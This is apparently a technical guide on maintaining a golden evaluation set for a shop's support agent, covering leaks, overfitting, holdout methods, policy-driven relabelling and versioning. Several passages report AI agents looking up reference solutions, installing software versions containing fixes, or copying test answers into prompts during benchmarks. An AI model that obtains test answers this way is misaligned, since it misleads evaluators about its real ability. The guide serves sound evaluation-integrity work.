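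The reason to remove a case from the set depends on where the case came from. A randomly drawn session represents the traffic of its time, so it should drop out of the weighted score after about a year. A case based on a past incident should stay as long as the same mistake is possible. The team can retire a case when the shop drops the product, tool or rule it tests, but not merely because the agent always passes it, since regression cases are supposed to pass.

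Each retired case should go into an archive with the date and reason it was retired. If the shop brings back its coffee subscription two years later, the team can start from the old cancellation cases instead of waiting for customers to find the same faults again.

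## Keeping the set from leaking or being overfitted

A golden set can match live use and still produce scores that are too high. One cause is contamination, where cases or answers have reached the agent, its model or its developers. Another is overfitting, where developers' repeated adjustments improve the agent's results on the set's 400 cases but not on other requests.

### How a private set leaks

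| Route | Check | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier trains its models on the shop's tests | Ask the model for details of a case that nobody could guess | A contract that forbids training on the shop's data |
| The shop fine-tunes (further trains) a model on its own traces | Search the training data for the sessions behind the cases | Remove those sessions and close copies before training |
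| A developer pastes a case into the prompt as an example | Compare the prompt with every case | Take examples only from cases set aside for development |
| The agent's searchable document store picks up test reports | Search the store for case identifiers and customers' messages | Keep the set out of folders that the store covers |
| The agent saves notes during a trial | Rerun the case with an empty memory | Delete all notes after each trial |
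| The agent finds the answer on the web | Read the log of searches and visited pages | Run offline, or allow only a few sites |
| The agent reads test files or old solutions in a shared repository | Search transcripts for those files | Store the set where the agent has no access |

LLM judges increase the risk posed by suppliers training their models on test data. The agent's model receives only the customer's messages and the tool results, but a judge's prompt also contains the criteria for passing. If an outside supplier runs the judge, the contract has to cover the judge's prompts too.

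A golden set in a shared repository can leak even if the deployed agent is a support agent that never reads code. Developers may ask a coding agent to improve the prompt, and if that agent can open the golden set, it can copy the answers into the prompt.

For prompts, documents and notes, the shop can use the overlap measure from *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It divides the length of the longest string of text that a test question shares with a web page by the length of the question. A value near 1 means the page probably contains the question. An LLM judge then decides whether the page also reveals the answer. On one benchmark, this judge found 83% of the answer leaks that people had found and raised no false alarms. The overlap measure misses paraphrases, so a low value doesn't rule out a leak.

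An agent can find useful information without cheating. It is supposed to read the refund policy, but it shouldn't find a file stating that the expected response to test case late-refund-017 is a refusal.

### How much leaks raise scores

Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, the agent found nearly a quarter of the questions online with their answers. It got about 95% of those right, compared with 87% overall. It scored only 62% on questions it found without the answer, probably because it searches longer when a question is hard, so comparing these groups doesn't isolate the effect of a leak. The researchers estimate that leaks raised scores by up to 4%.

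Agents that use a leaked answer could often have solved the task without it. Cursor, a company that makes a coding agent, checked Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-Bench Pro and found that the model had looked up the existing fix in 63% of them. Those successes contributed about 55 points to its score of 87.1%. When Cursor hid the code's later history and restricted internet access, the score fell by only 14 points, to 73.0%, so the model could apparently solve most of those tasks by itself. Anthropic found 11 leaked solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches. When it blocked the pages and reran the problems, the model still got eight right.

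Leaks can also be rare. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that agents looked up answers in at least 0.1% of its runs on SWE-bench Verified. In some of these runs, the agent installed a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. It also recommends giving the intended solution to the model that reviews transcripts, so that it can flag successful runs that solved the task differently.

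Even with the internet blocked, an agent can find the answer if its files contain it. Superconductor, a software company, caught coding agents searching GitHub for the reference solution. It now deletes every later version of the code before a trial but keeps the earlier history, which a real engineer would have. The best way to measure a leak's effect is to close the route and rerun the affected cases.

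### What models remembered from SWE-bench Verified

Training leaks are harder to detect because no search appears in the transcript. OpenAI looked for them in its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, which also found the benchmark's flawed tests. It had begun to suspect leaks when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. The hidden tests for one task needed a parameter that the task description didn't explicitly require, yet the model's reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

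OpenAI then used GPT-5 to test what GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview had memorised about each task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, tests and correct fix. It had 15 turns to question the other model and could change its approach after each reply. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

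All three models remembered some tasks:

- GPT-5.2 received part of a task description and produced the fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint didn't mention. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, though the model put the check a few lines too early.
- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method that the fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only the task's ID and reproduced details of the description and the fix, down to the line numbers.

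OpenAI published examples but no overall rate, so we don't know how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised. Because the tasks come from widely discussed public code, the probe is not evidence that suppliers train on a company's private tests. The same method found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete fix.

The shop can try a smaller version of this probe with 20 cases that it has sent to the supplier for months and 20 new ones that it has never sent. It gives the model each customer's opening message and asks for the order number, which has 12 digits and can't be guessed. A correct refusal would not be evidence of a leak, because the model could work it out from the policy. If the model produces the right numbers only for the old cases, those cases have leaked. If it produces none, they may still have leaked, since a model can learn from a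 case without being able to reproduce it.

### Overfitting without a leak

Developers can overfit to a set without showing it to the agent, by keeping the changes that raise the score. Suppose they try 20 wordings of the prompt, none of which makes the agent better. If an unchanged agent's score has a standard deviation of 1.0 point, the best of the 20 will typically score about 1.9 points above its true average.

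Running the winner again removes that kind of luck. It doesn't help if the new wording reliably fixes a few cases but not similar requests from other customers. For example, a developer might add "boots with scuffed soles are not unused" to the prompt. The boots case then passes every time, but the agent still refunds scuffed sandals.

*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, reports an experiment that shows how much reusing test data can inflate a score. The researchers gave 20,000 examples random labels, so no model could do better than 50% on new data. They split the examples in half and looked for variables that seemed to predict the labels in both halves. A model built from 500 such variables scored over 63% on the half that was supposed to be an independent test.

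In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) warns that a company can overfit to a benchmark it uses repeatedly to test improvements before deploying them.

### A budget for reusing the set

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš et al., 2019) treats a test set as something a team uses up. The software calculates how many labelled examples the team needs for a given number of tests, then warns the team when the set needs replacing.

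Suppose the team wants every measured pass rate to be within ε of the true one, with a risk of at most δ that any of them is further off. If it chooses all H versions before seeing any results, it needs

n = (ln H − ln δ)/(2ε²)

If developers learn after each test whether the version passed, the number rises to

n = (H ln 2 − ln δ)/(2ε²)

The difference comes from how many versions the developers might test. Each pass-or-fail result can lead them to a different next version, so the estimate has to hold for all of the up to 2^H possible histories after H results.

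With a tolerance of five points and a risk of 0.01%, one test needs 1,843 examples. Thirty-two tests chosen in advance need 2,536, and 32 tests with feedback need 6,279. If the shop accepts a tolerance of ten points and a risk of 5%, its 400 cases are enough for 149 tests chosen in advance but only seven with feedback.

These are worst-case figures, and comparing similar versions takes far fewer labels. In one competition, the basic formula required 44,268 examples to make seven comparisons to within two points. Renggli and colleagues needed only 5,509 because successive models differed on at most 10% of their answers.

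Even so, the budgets suit simple classifiers better than agents. Renggli and colleagues assume that an engineer can label an example in two seconds. If an agent case takes an hour to build, 6,279 cases would take one person about three years. The formulas also require a random sample of cases, and the shop's incident cases aren't one.

### Revealing less about the results

A cheaper solution is to give developers less information. In one of Renggli and colleagues' schemes, developers learn only whether each version passed, and the team replaces the set as soon as one does. Until then every result is a failure, so differences in results can't influence which version developers try next. The set therefore allows as many tests as if they had chosen every version in advance. This works well when passing is rare, but a team that releases often would have to keep building new sets.

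The Ladder, an algorithm by Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, hides small changes in the score. It shows a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a clear margin:

new score > best score + s/√n

The scoring system shows a new version's score only if it beats the previous best by more than s/√n, where n is the number of cases and s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the two versions. Otherwise, it shows the previous best again. Suppose the best prompt so far passes 360 of 400 cases, and a new prompt changes 32 results. The margin is then about 1.4 percentage points, or six cases. If the new prompt passes 368 cases, the system shows its score of 92%, but if it passes 364, the system still shows 90%.

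In the worst case, the error of an ordinary leaderboard grows in proportion to √(k/n) after k submissions on n test cases. The Ladder's error grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so many more submissions add little error. The shop could use the Ladder to compare experimental prompts, but not to approve releases, because it would also show 90% for a prompt that passes only 340 cases.

The reusable holdout, from Dwork and colleagues, works with two sets. Developers can study one freely but can only ask questions about the other, such as how often a version passes:

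1. The software compares the answers from the two sets, with a little random noise in the threshold for a difference.
2. If they are close, it returns the answer from the open set, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden one.
3. If they differ, it returns the hidden answer plus noise and deducts one from a budget B.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

For m questions, a tolerance of τ and an error risk of β, the hidden set has to grow roughly in proportion to

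√B × ln(m/β)/τ²

B counts only the questions where the sets disagree, so developers can also ask many questions where they agree. In the experiment with random labels, this method kept the reported accuracy close to 50%. A set of 400 cases is too small for the guarantees to apply, but the shop can still copy the idea by telling developers only whether the hidden cases broadly agree with the visible ones.

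### Why reuse often does less harm

Experience with public benchmarks is more reassuring than the theory. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on ImageNet's 50,000 test images, yet *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that the best models also do well on newly collected images. Evidence from Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, is more mixed. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) says that fresh test data frequently revealed significant overfitting in Kaggle competitions. But *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) reports that a later study of about a hundred competitions found little overfitting. The later study is stronger evidence because of its size.

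Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and text models to measure the effect of this practice. They chose each model's settings by its score on either the test set or separate data. Choosing on the test set raised average scores by 0.1 to 2.8 points, usually less than the normal variation between runs. Only two pairs of neighbours in the rankings swapped places when all the models were tuned on the test set, but 18 of 40 models overtook a rival when each was the only one tuned that way.

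The shop's comparisons can easily resemble the unfair version of this experiment, because developers have just tuned the new agent on the current cases but may have tuned the approved one on an older set. The experiment also used random settings, whereas the shop's developers read each failure before deciding what to change. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no harm from repeated tuning in about 60% of runs, which leaves about 40% with some harm.

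Blum and Hardt suggest one reason overfitting to a reused set is sometimes not a major problem. People who check only whether a new version clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder. This is a good habit for the shop too, but because the shop has 400 cases instead of 50,000, it has good reason to keep some hidden.

### Three groups of cases

The shop could divide its cases like this:

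| Group | Size | Who sees the cases | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development cases | 250 | Everyone | Daily testing and fixing |
| Held-out slice | 150 | A reviewer outside the development team | A pass or fail before each release |
| Fresh sessions | 50 a month | The annotators and the reviewer | A check on the other two groups |

Related cases have to stay in the same slice. If the day-30 refund is a development case and the day-31 refund is held out, tuning on the first will affect the result on the second. The same applies to different wordings of one request.

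When a version fails on the held-out slice, the reviewer can tell developers the area, such as refunds, without describing the case. If developers need to read the transcript to fix a serious problem, the case becomes a development case and the reviewer replaces it in the held-out slice.

*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, recommends keeping several test sets and turning the old one into development data after each round. The shop's 50 fresh sessions a month add up to 150 in a quarter, enough for a new held-out slice. The team should draw extra suspected-fraud sessions, since a random 150 would include only about three. At the changeover, it should run the approved agent on both the old and new slices, so that if scores drop because the new slice is harder, nobody concludes that the agent got worse.

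Under Renggli and colleagues' formula, 150 cases are just enough for one test with a ten-point tolerance and a 5% risk. Replacing the slice after every release would be expensive, and evidence from benchmarks suggests it's rarely necessary. Replacing it every quarter, or after half a dozen releases if that comes sooner, is a reasonable compromise.

### When the scores move apart

Suppose that after three months the scores are:

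| | Development cases | Held-out slice | Fresh sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 90% | 89% | 84% |
| New version | 96% | 90% | 85% |

The new version scores 11 points lower on fresh sessions than on development cases, but overfitting explains only part of this gap. The approved version scores about the same on the other two groups but also does worse on fresh sessions, so the fresh sessions are probably harder or their new labels contain more mistakes. Traffic may also have changed, so the team should apply the same slice weights to all three groups.

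The gains are more informative than the gap. The new version gained six points on the development cases but only one on each of the held-out slice and the fresh sessions. The other five points probably come from overfitting. If about 8% of results changed in each group and the team collected 150 fresh sessions, the standard error of the five-point difference is about 2.4 points, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation.

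If the held-out score had instead risen to 95% while the fresh score stayed at 85%, the held-out cases might have leaked, or the new version might handle some recent kind of request badly. Sessions from after the supplier finished training the model are especially useful here, because the model can't have learned from them.

Small groups can also produce gaps by chance. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Trace Evolution Bench*, ran an unchanged DeepSeek agent four times on the same 40 held-out coding tasks. Across three such sets of runs, the gaps between the best and worst scores were 5, 7.5 and 12.5 points. When they test an agent that learns from its own traces, they therefore subtract the change in an unchanged agent's score and ignore any remainder within the unchanged agent's normal range. The shop can do the same by rerunning the approved version alongside the new one.

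### When incidents become targets

Adding every serious failure to the set creates a problem, because developers will work on the agent until it passes each added case. They should do this for the session in which the shop's agent sent a replacement phone to a thief, but passing that case will then show only that this particular failure hasn't returned.

Suppose an agent sends a replacement phone to a thief who gave a new address, and a developer responds by adding "never send a replacement phone to a new address" to the prompt. To test whether this fix is too narrow, someone else can write several related cases before the developer starts work. In one, the thief asks for a laptop. In another, he asks to redirect a parcel already in transit. In a third, an honest customer has moved house and can prove her identity. The original incident and one or two of these become development cases, and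 the rest are held out. If the agent passes the development cases but fails the held-out ones, the fix hasn't taught it the policy beyond the original incident.

The team should also report incident cases separately. A set that gains five repaired incidents a month will show a rising pass rate even if the agent gets no better at anything else.

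## Revising the set when policy changes

The shop now cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. The agent and the customers are the same as last week, but part of the golden set is out of date. The policy clause field in the case records shows that 60 of the 400 cases cite the rule:

| When the customer asks | Cases | Old expected behaviour | New expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 to 14 | 20 | Refund | Refund |
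| Day 15 to 30 | 25 | Refund | Refuse, giving the 14-day limit |
| After day 30 | 15 | Refuse, giving the 30-day limit | Refuse, giving the 14-day limit |

If nobody revises the set, an agent that follows the new policy perfectly will lose 6.25 points (25/400) on the 25 reversed cases alone, while an agent that ignores the change will lose none. The compliant agent could lose another 3.75 points on the 15 late requests if their graders still require the old reason.

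### Wrong agent, outdated label or undecided policy

A failed case can now mean three different things:

| Cause | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is wrong | It pays a refund on day 20 because its prompt still gives 30 days | Fix the agent |
| The label is outdated | It refuses on day 20, and the case requires a refund | Relabel the case |
| Nobody has decided the policy | The customer ordered before the change and asks after it | Get a ruling before changing either |

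*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) separates the policy as written from the policy an organisation wants. Choi and colleagues looked for τ-bench tasks where the two seemed to differ. In one airline task, the written policy gives insured passengers a refund if they cancel for health or weather reasons, but the expected action is a refund for other reasons too. They treated the expected action as what the airline wanted and clarified the policy to match.

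Princeton HAL's agent leaderboard *τ-bench (airline, clean)* handles such contradictions the opposite way. If a task's expected action breaks the written policy, the leaderboard counts that action as an error and drops the task. Either choice is defensible for an invented airline, because there is nobody to ask, but the shop's product owner should decide such cases for the shop.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) includes a check that can shorten the list of cases to ask about. A language model splits the policy into single rules, and a judge decides whether each label follows from the rules and the facts of the case. The judge then repeats the check twice, once with the rules that the label depends on removed and once with the same number of randomly chosen rules removed. A sound label should no longer follow in the first repeat but should still follow in the second. If a label doesn't follow even from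 the full policy, the cause may be a gap in the policy, a wrong label or a mistake by the judge, so a person still has to review the case. The judge also sees the label, which makes it easier to justify a doubtful one.

### The order of work

1. Record the decision and its effective date.
2. Find every case that depends on the clause.
3. Relabel those cases.
4. Add cases on either side of the new limit.
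5. Have someone approve the changes.
6. Rerun the old and new agents.

Approval comes before the rerun because once the team has seen the results, it knows which disputed labels would help the new agent.

### Which orders the new rule covers

A rule of "14 days from 1 September" also needs to specify whether the date applies to orders, deliveries or refund requests. Suppose a customer orders boots on 28 August, receives them on 2 September and asks for a refund on 20 September, 18 days after delivery. If the new rule covers orders placed from 1 September, the old 30-day limit still applies to her and she gets the refund. If it covers deliveries or requests from that date, she doesn't. Since she was promised 30 days when she bought the boots, the choice may also need legal review.

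If the product owner chooses the order date, the agent has to apply both limits until early October, when the refund period for the last August orders ends. The decision record should contain the old and new wording, the orders covered, the effective date, the reason and the name of the person who decided.

The effective date also affects the dates inside the cases. The original boots case takes place on 20 May, when the 30-day rule still applied. If the team keeps that date, an agent that understands the effective date will correctly apply the old rule, and the set won't test the new one. The team can move every date in the case forward by 180 days, so that the boots arrive on 29 September and the customer writes on 16 November. Some cases should keep an August order date to test the transition.

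### Finding and relabelling the cases

Searching for the clause number finds the 60 cases that cite it, but other parts of the set may depend on the rule without citing it. An account case might include a question about how long refunds are available. The LLM judge's prompt may contain worked examples with the old limit, and the human labels that the team used to calibrate the judge may also be out of date. The team should search all of these for "30 days" and "a month". A language model can suggest other items that may need updating. *ARGUS* (2026), which deals with changing advertising rules, uses a model in the role of a prosecutor to challenge outdated labels in historical data. At the shop, an expert would decide whether each challenge was right.

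At Pinterest, experts relabel the existing golden set under the new guidelines and keep both sets of labels. Tian, Paine and colleagues call the difference between the two sets of labels the "policy delta" in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026). The policy and product teams use it to see what the new wording does before anyone changes a moderation system. At the shop, the only changes should be 25 refunds that become refusals. If the label on an exchange case also changes, either the expert has misread the policy or the new wording has an effect that nobody intended.

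Code can do much of the relabelling when a rule depends on dates or amounts. For example, it can apply a 14-day limit to orders placed on or after 1 September and a 30-day limit to earlier ones. A mistake in the code, such as counting from the order date instead of the delivery date, could mislabel every case. An expert should therefore label the 60 cases without seeing the code's answers, which takes five hours at five minutes a case.

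Akhtyamov (2026), in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, simulated what happens when a team doesn't relabel past cases after a policy change. A program checked a lender's customers against a compliance rule, the rule changed, and a search procedure proposed repairs to the program. A release gate accepted a repair only if it clearly reduced errors on past cases and broke very few correct answers. With the old labels, the gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct repair 470 times. With labels recalculated under the new rule, it accepted 144 of 7,449 proposals, and none of these increased errors on separate past cases.

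The simulation used synthetic data and no language model, so the acceptance rates don't carry over to real agents. The complete rejection was almost logically guaranteed, because a correct repair counts as a series of errors under the old labels.

### Cases around the new limit

The old pair of cases at day 30 and day 31 no longer tests a limit for new orders, since both requests are late. The shop needs new ones:

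| Order placed | Request | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 September | Day 14 | Refund |
| 5 September | Day 15 | Refuse |
| 31 August | Day 20 | Refund under the old limit |
| 1 September | Day 20 | Refuse |
| 5 September | Day 20, quoting a confirmation email that still promised 30 days | Pass to staff |

The policy didn't cover the last request, so the product owner had to decide it. Writing boundary cases often exposes questions like this while there is still time to settle them.

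Choi and colleagues wrote three "sister tasks" for each task affected by a policy gap. The first tests the rule alone in a simple conversation, the second applies it to a different customer or situation, and the third adds distractions. The shop could test day 15 with the boots, then with a kettle, then with a customer who complains about the courier while asking about two orders, one from August and one from September. An agent that passes the first two and fails the third probably has the rule right but fails to apply it in a longer conversation.

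### Running both agents under both policies

After approval, the team runs the old agent, whose prompt gives 30 days, and the new agent, whose prompt gives 14 days for new orders. It grades both under the old and new criteria. For simplicity, the table leaves out the boundary cases and uses one trial per case:

| Cases | Old agent, old criteria | Old agent, new criteria | New agent, old criteria | New agent, new criteria |
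|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 that don't depend on the rule | 304 | 304 | 298 | 298 |
| 20 at day 0 to 14 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| 25 at day 15 to 30 | 23 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| 15 after day 30 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Total passes | 360 (90.0%) | 323 (80.8%) | 318 (79.5%) | 355 (88.8%) |

Under the new criteria, the new agent scores 8 points higher than the old one. It passes 38 more of the cases under the refund rule, but six fewer of the 340 others. The shop should report the two groups separately, because the overall score doesn't show that loss. This result contradicts Tian and colleagues' argument that scoring against the new labels is enough to detect regressions because an agent that gets worse at rules still in force will have a lower overall score.

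The net loss of six cases may be due to chance. If 18 cases newly failed and 12 newly passed, the drop is 1.8 points with a standard error of 1.6, so the team needs repeated trials. But a repair can do a lot of damage elsewhere. One proposal in Akhtyamov's simulation removed 287 false alarms and added only four, yet would have broken 864 of 6,696 previously correct answers.

The behavioural baseline needs revising too. If 600 of the 5,000 weekly refund requests arrive between day 15 and day 30, refusals will eventually rise from 9% to about 21% of requests, even if the agent works perfectly. Without a new expected range, the live monitors would report this increase as a fault.

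### Versioning the whole set together

A score depends on the cases, labels, graders and environment, so one version number should cover all of them. Version 5 of the shop's set might consist of the cases with their new dates, the labels for the 14-day policy, the judge with its revised prompt, and a sandbox whose refund tool has the order date. Combining the new labels with the old sandbox could cause failures that aren't the agent's fault.

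Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* describes how a public collection of more than 200 AI tests gives each test a version such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change may make results incomparable with earlier ones, and the letter advances when a change affects how people run the test. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* warns that people who ignore the number may mistake a change in the test for an improvement in the model. The shop's refund change would raise the number, but correcting a spelling mistake in a reviewer's note would not.

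*BC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents for business software, assigns versions to its dataset, its test environment and the software around each model, so the researchers can avoid rerunning every model after each small update. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) recommends a numbered release with a public list of changes and a digest for every task. A digest is a short code computed from a file's contents, so even a one-word edit changes it.

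Graders can change without anyone editing them. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a Gemini judge graded 150 answers twice, a day apart. It labelled 75 of them "endorse" the first time, but gave 24 of those a different label the second time. The probable cause was the program that sent answers to the judge, which had updated itself and begun adding about 520 tokens before the researchers' prompt. The researchers then kept the program at one version and switched off automatic updates. The shop should record the version of any such program along with the judge's model and prompt.

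### Keeping the old labels

The team shouldn't overwrite the old labels. If a customer complains in December about a refund decision from July, or a manager asks why a version passed in August, the answer depends on the rules and labels of that time. A day-20 refund case might have this history:

| Expected behaviour | Applies to orders placed | Label recorded | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Before 1 September | 3 March | Clause 4.1, 30 days |
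| Refuse | From 1 September | 4 September | Clause 4.1 revised, 14 days |

The record needs both the date the rule took effect and the date the team updated the label, which in this example was three days later. If the team approved a release on 2 September, the record shows that it tested the release against outdated labels. The team should also keep the old graders and environments in working order. Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to install an earlier version of a test to reproduce old results.

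Akhtyamov's design logs each proposed change, its test result and the decision before the change goes live. Each entry contains a digest of the previous one, so anyone can detect a deleted or reordered entry. An ordinary version-control system gives the shop similar protection. Lenders may need stronger records, but the April 2026 US guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI, so it provides no template for those records.

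### Comparing scores across versions

Anchor cases stay unchanged across versions of the set so that the team can compare scores. The 340 cases that don't depend on the refund rule are natural anchors, provided their graders and environment also stay the same. Some anchors should come from the held-out slice, because developers become too familiar with cases that stay in use for a long time.

Anchors can also help identify other cases that have shifted. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the difficulty of test questions across translations. Its anchors are the quarter of questions whose difficulty rankings vary least. It uses them to put both languages on the same scale, then tests whether each remaining question has become harder or easier. The shop could use a simpler version of this method to find cases whose difficulty changed when the team moved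 their dates.

Another way to connect two versions is to run the same agents on both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that exam designers link different forms of an exam through shared questions or shared candidates. People can rarely sit every form, but a model can. The shop could run the approved agent and each new candidate on both versions until early October, when the last orders under the old rule pass their limit. For each agent, it calculates

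link = score on the new version − score on the old version

If the link is similar for every agent, the team can add it to older scores. For example, replacing some random cases with harder ones might lower every agent's score by about three points. But for the refund change, the link is −9.25 points for the old agent and +9.25 for the new one, so no single adjustment can convert old scores into new ones. A trend line through both versions would be meaningless in this case, and also if nobody ran any agent on both versions and there are no anchors.

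Revising a set can change scores substantially, as two public benchmarks show. *Benchmarks as Software* compared 19 agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and its repaired successor, 2.1. The rankings had a correlation of 0.958 and no agent moved more than three places, but individual scores shifted by up to 12 points. The best accuracy on Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* is 58.8%, compared with 83.1% on the clean version, which leaves out 24 of the 50 tasks. A chart that joined these two results would show a jump caused by the choice of tasks.

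Regrading old transcripts is cheaper than rerunning agents, but it can change the agents' ranking. The *τ-bench* developers have merged many corrections from outside audits, including one by Amazon, into their airline, retail and telecoms tasks. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined a τ²-bench release that changed the criteria for 14 of 50 airline tasks without changing the policy or the database. The release notes listed the fixes but did not include a warning that old and new scores might not be comparable. Regrading 800 older trials changed 77 results, changed models' scores by −7 to +2.5 points, and reversed the order of two models. A later change to the banking tasks, which came with a clear warning, moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

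Regrading shows how often the old behaviour of the shop's agent would break the new rule, but not how the old agent would have behaved with the new policy in its prompt.

The clearest chart for the shop shows the anchors as one continuous line and the overall score as a line that breaks where version 5 begins. The team can also plot the share of trials that met the policy in force at the time. That line is valid across versions, but it measures compliance with changing rules, so a rise doesn't necessarily mean the agent has become more capable.

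### Relabelling failures to pass a release

Suppose the new agent narrowly misses its margin, and a developer finds eight failed cases with doubtful labels. Even if all eight corrections are right, the resulting score may be misleading, because the set may also contain wrong labels that let the agent pass cases it should have failed. If there are four of these, correcting only the failures raises the agent's score by two points, while correcting all 12 labels raises it by one.

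*SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026), from LinkedIn's search team, describes how experts re-examined human labels that an LLM judge had disputed. The judge had often found evidence in long documents that people had overlooked. After the corrections, the kappa between judge and labels rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The corrections may well have been right, but changing only disputed labels to match the judge always increases agreement. Rechecking a random sample of undisputed labels as well would have shown how many errors the judge and the people shared.

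Three safeguards make this harder to abuse:

- **Separate approval.** Someone whose release doesn't depend on the result approves each changed label. Zhou recommends dividing responsibility for tests in regulated software among developers, independent validators and domain experts.
- **Written reasons.** Each change cites a policy clause or a dated decision. "The new answer seems fine" is not a reason.
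- **Counts of changed labels.** Each release report states how many labels changed, and how many of the changes helped or hurt the new agent.

For the refund change, the new criteria turn 38 of the new agent's failures into passes and one pass into a failure. All 39 cases cite the revised clause, so the imbalance isn't suspicious. Eight changes that each turned a failure into a pass under a different, unrelated clause would warrant more scrutiny if they were made the day before a release. Even that pattern wouldn't prove bad faith, because people mostly read failures and are therefore more likely to notice criteria that wrongly fail the agent.

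The team should freeze the set once a full comparison begins. Corrections found during the comparison go into the next version. If a wrong label would by itself block a release, the reviewer can approve an exception, but the team then regrades both agents and reports the scores before and after the correction.

### The case for fast edits

These checks delay updates to the set. If approval takes three weeks, every test of an agent that follows the new policy produces 25 false failures in the meantime. Developers learn to ignore failures, including real ones. Product staff usually hear about a policy change first and understand it best, so making them wait for a central team can leave the set less accurate.

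Le and colleagues at LinkedIn kept their reference set to a few hundred expert-labelled examples so that they could update it within hours of a policy revision. Experts flag grades that follow the policy but seem wrong to them, and settle the disagreements with the product team in regular meetings. LinkedIn also versions each policy, because unversioned changes had looked like "false regressions" and damaged trust in the scores.

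Anthropic tried several ways of maintaining its tests and found it worked best to have a central team handle the infrastructure while people from the rest of the company contribute cases and run the tests themselves. Contributors can submit cases as pull requests, which others can review before the changes take effect. This is one company's experience, with no published comparison of the alternatives, but it shows that open contribution doesn't require giving up review.

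The shop can make most edits quick and reserve the slower checks for edits that could change a release decision:

| Change | Who can propose it | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| A correction to a note | Anyone | Nobody, but the system logs it |
| A new case under an existing rule | Anyone, including support staff | One domain expert |
| A grader or sandbox change | The engineer who maintains the tests | A second engineer, after grading answers with known verdicts |
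| A reversed label or a relaxed criterion | A domain expert | A reviewer outside the team that wants the release |
| A new policy or effective date | Anyone | The product owner, with a lawyer where necessary |

In a small company, one person may hold several of these roles, as long as nobody approves a label that decides their own release. The reviewer should answer within a working day. If the product owner needs longer to settle a policy question, the team can suspend the affected cases for both agents and report how many it left out. The team shouldn't release a version that will face the same question from real customers unless the agent passes those customers to staff.
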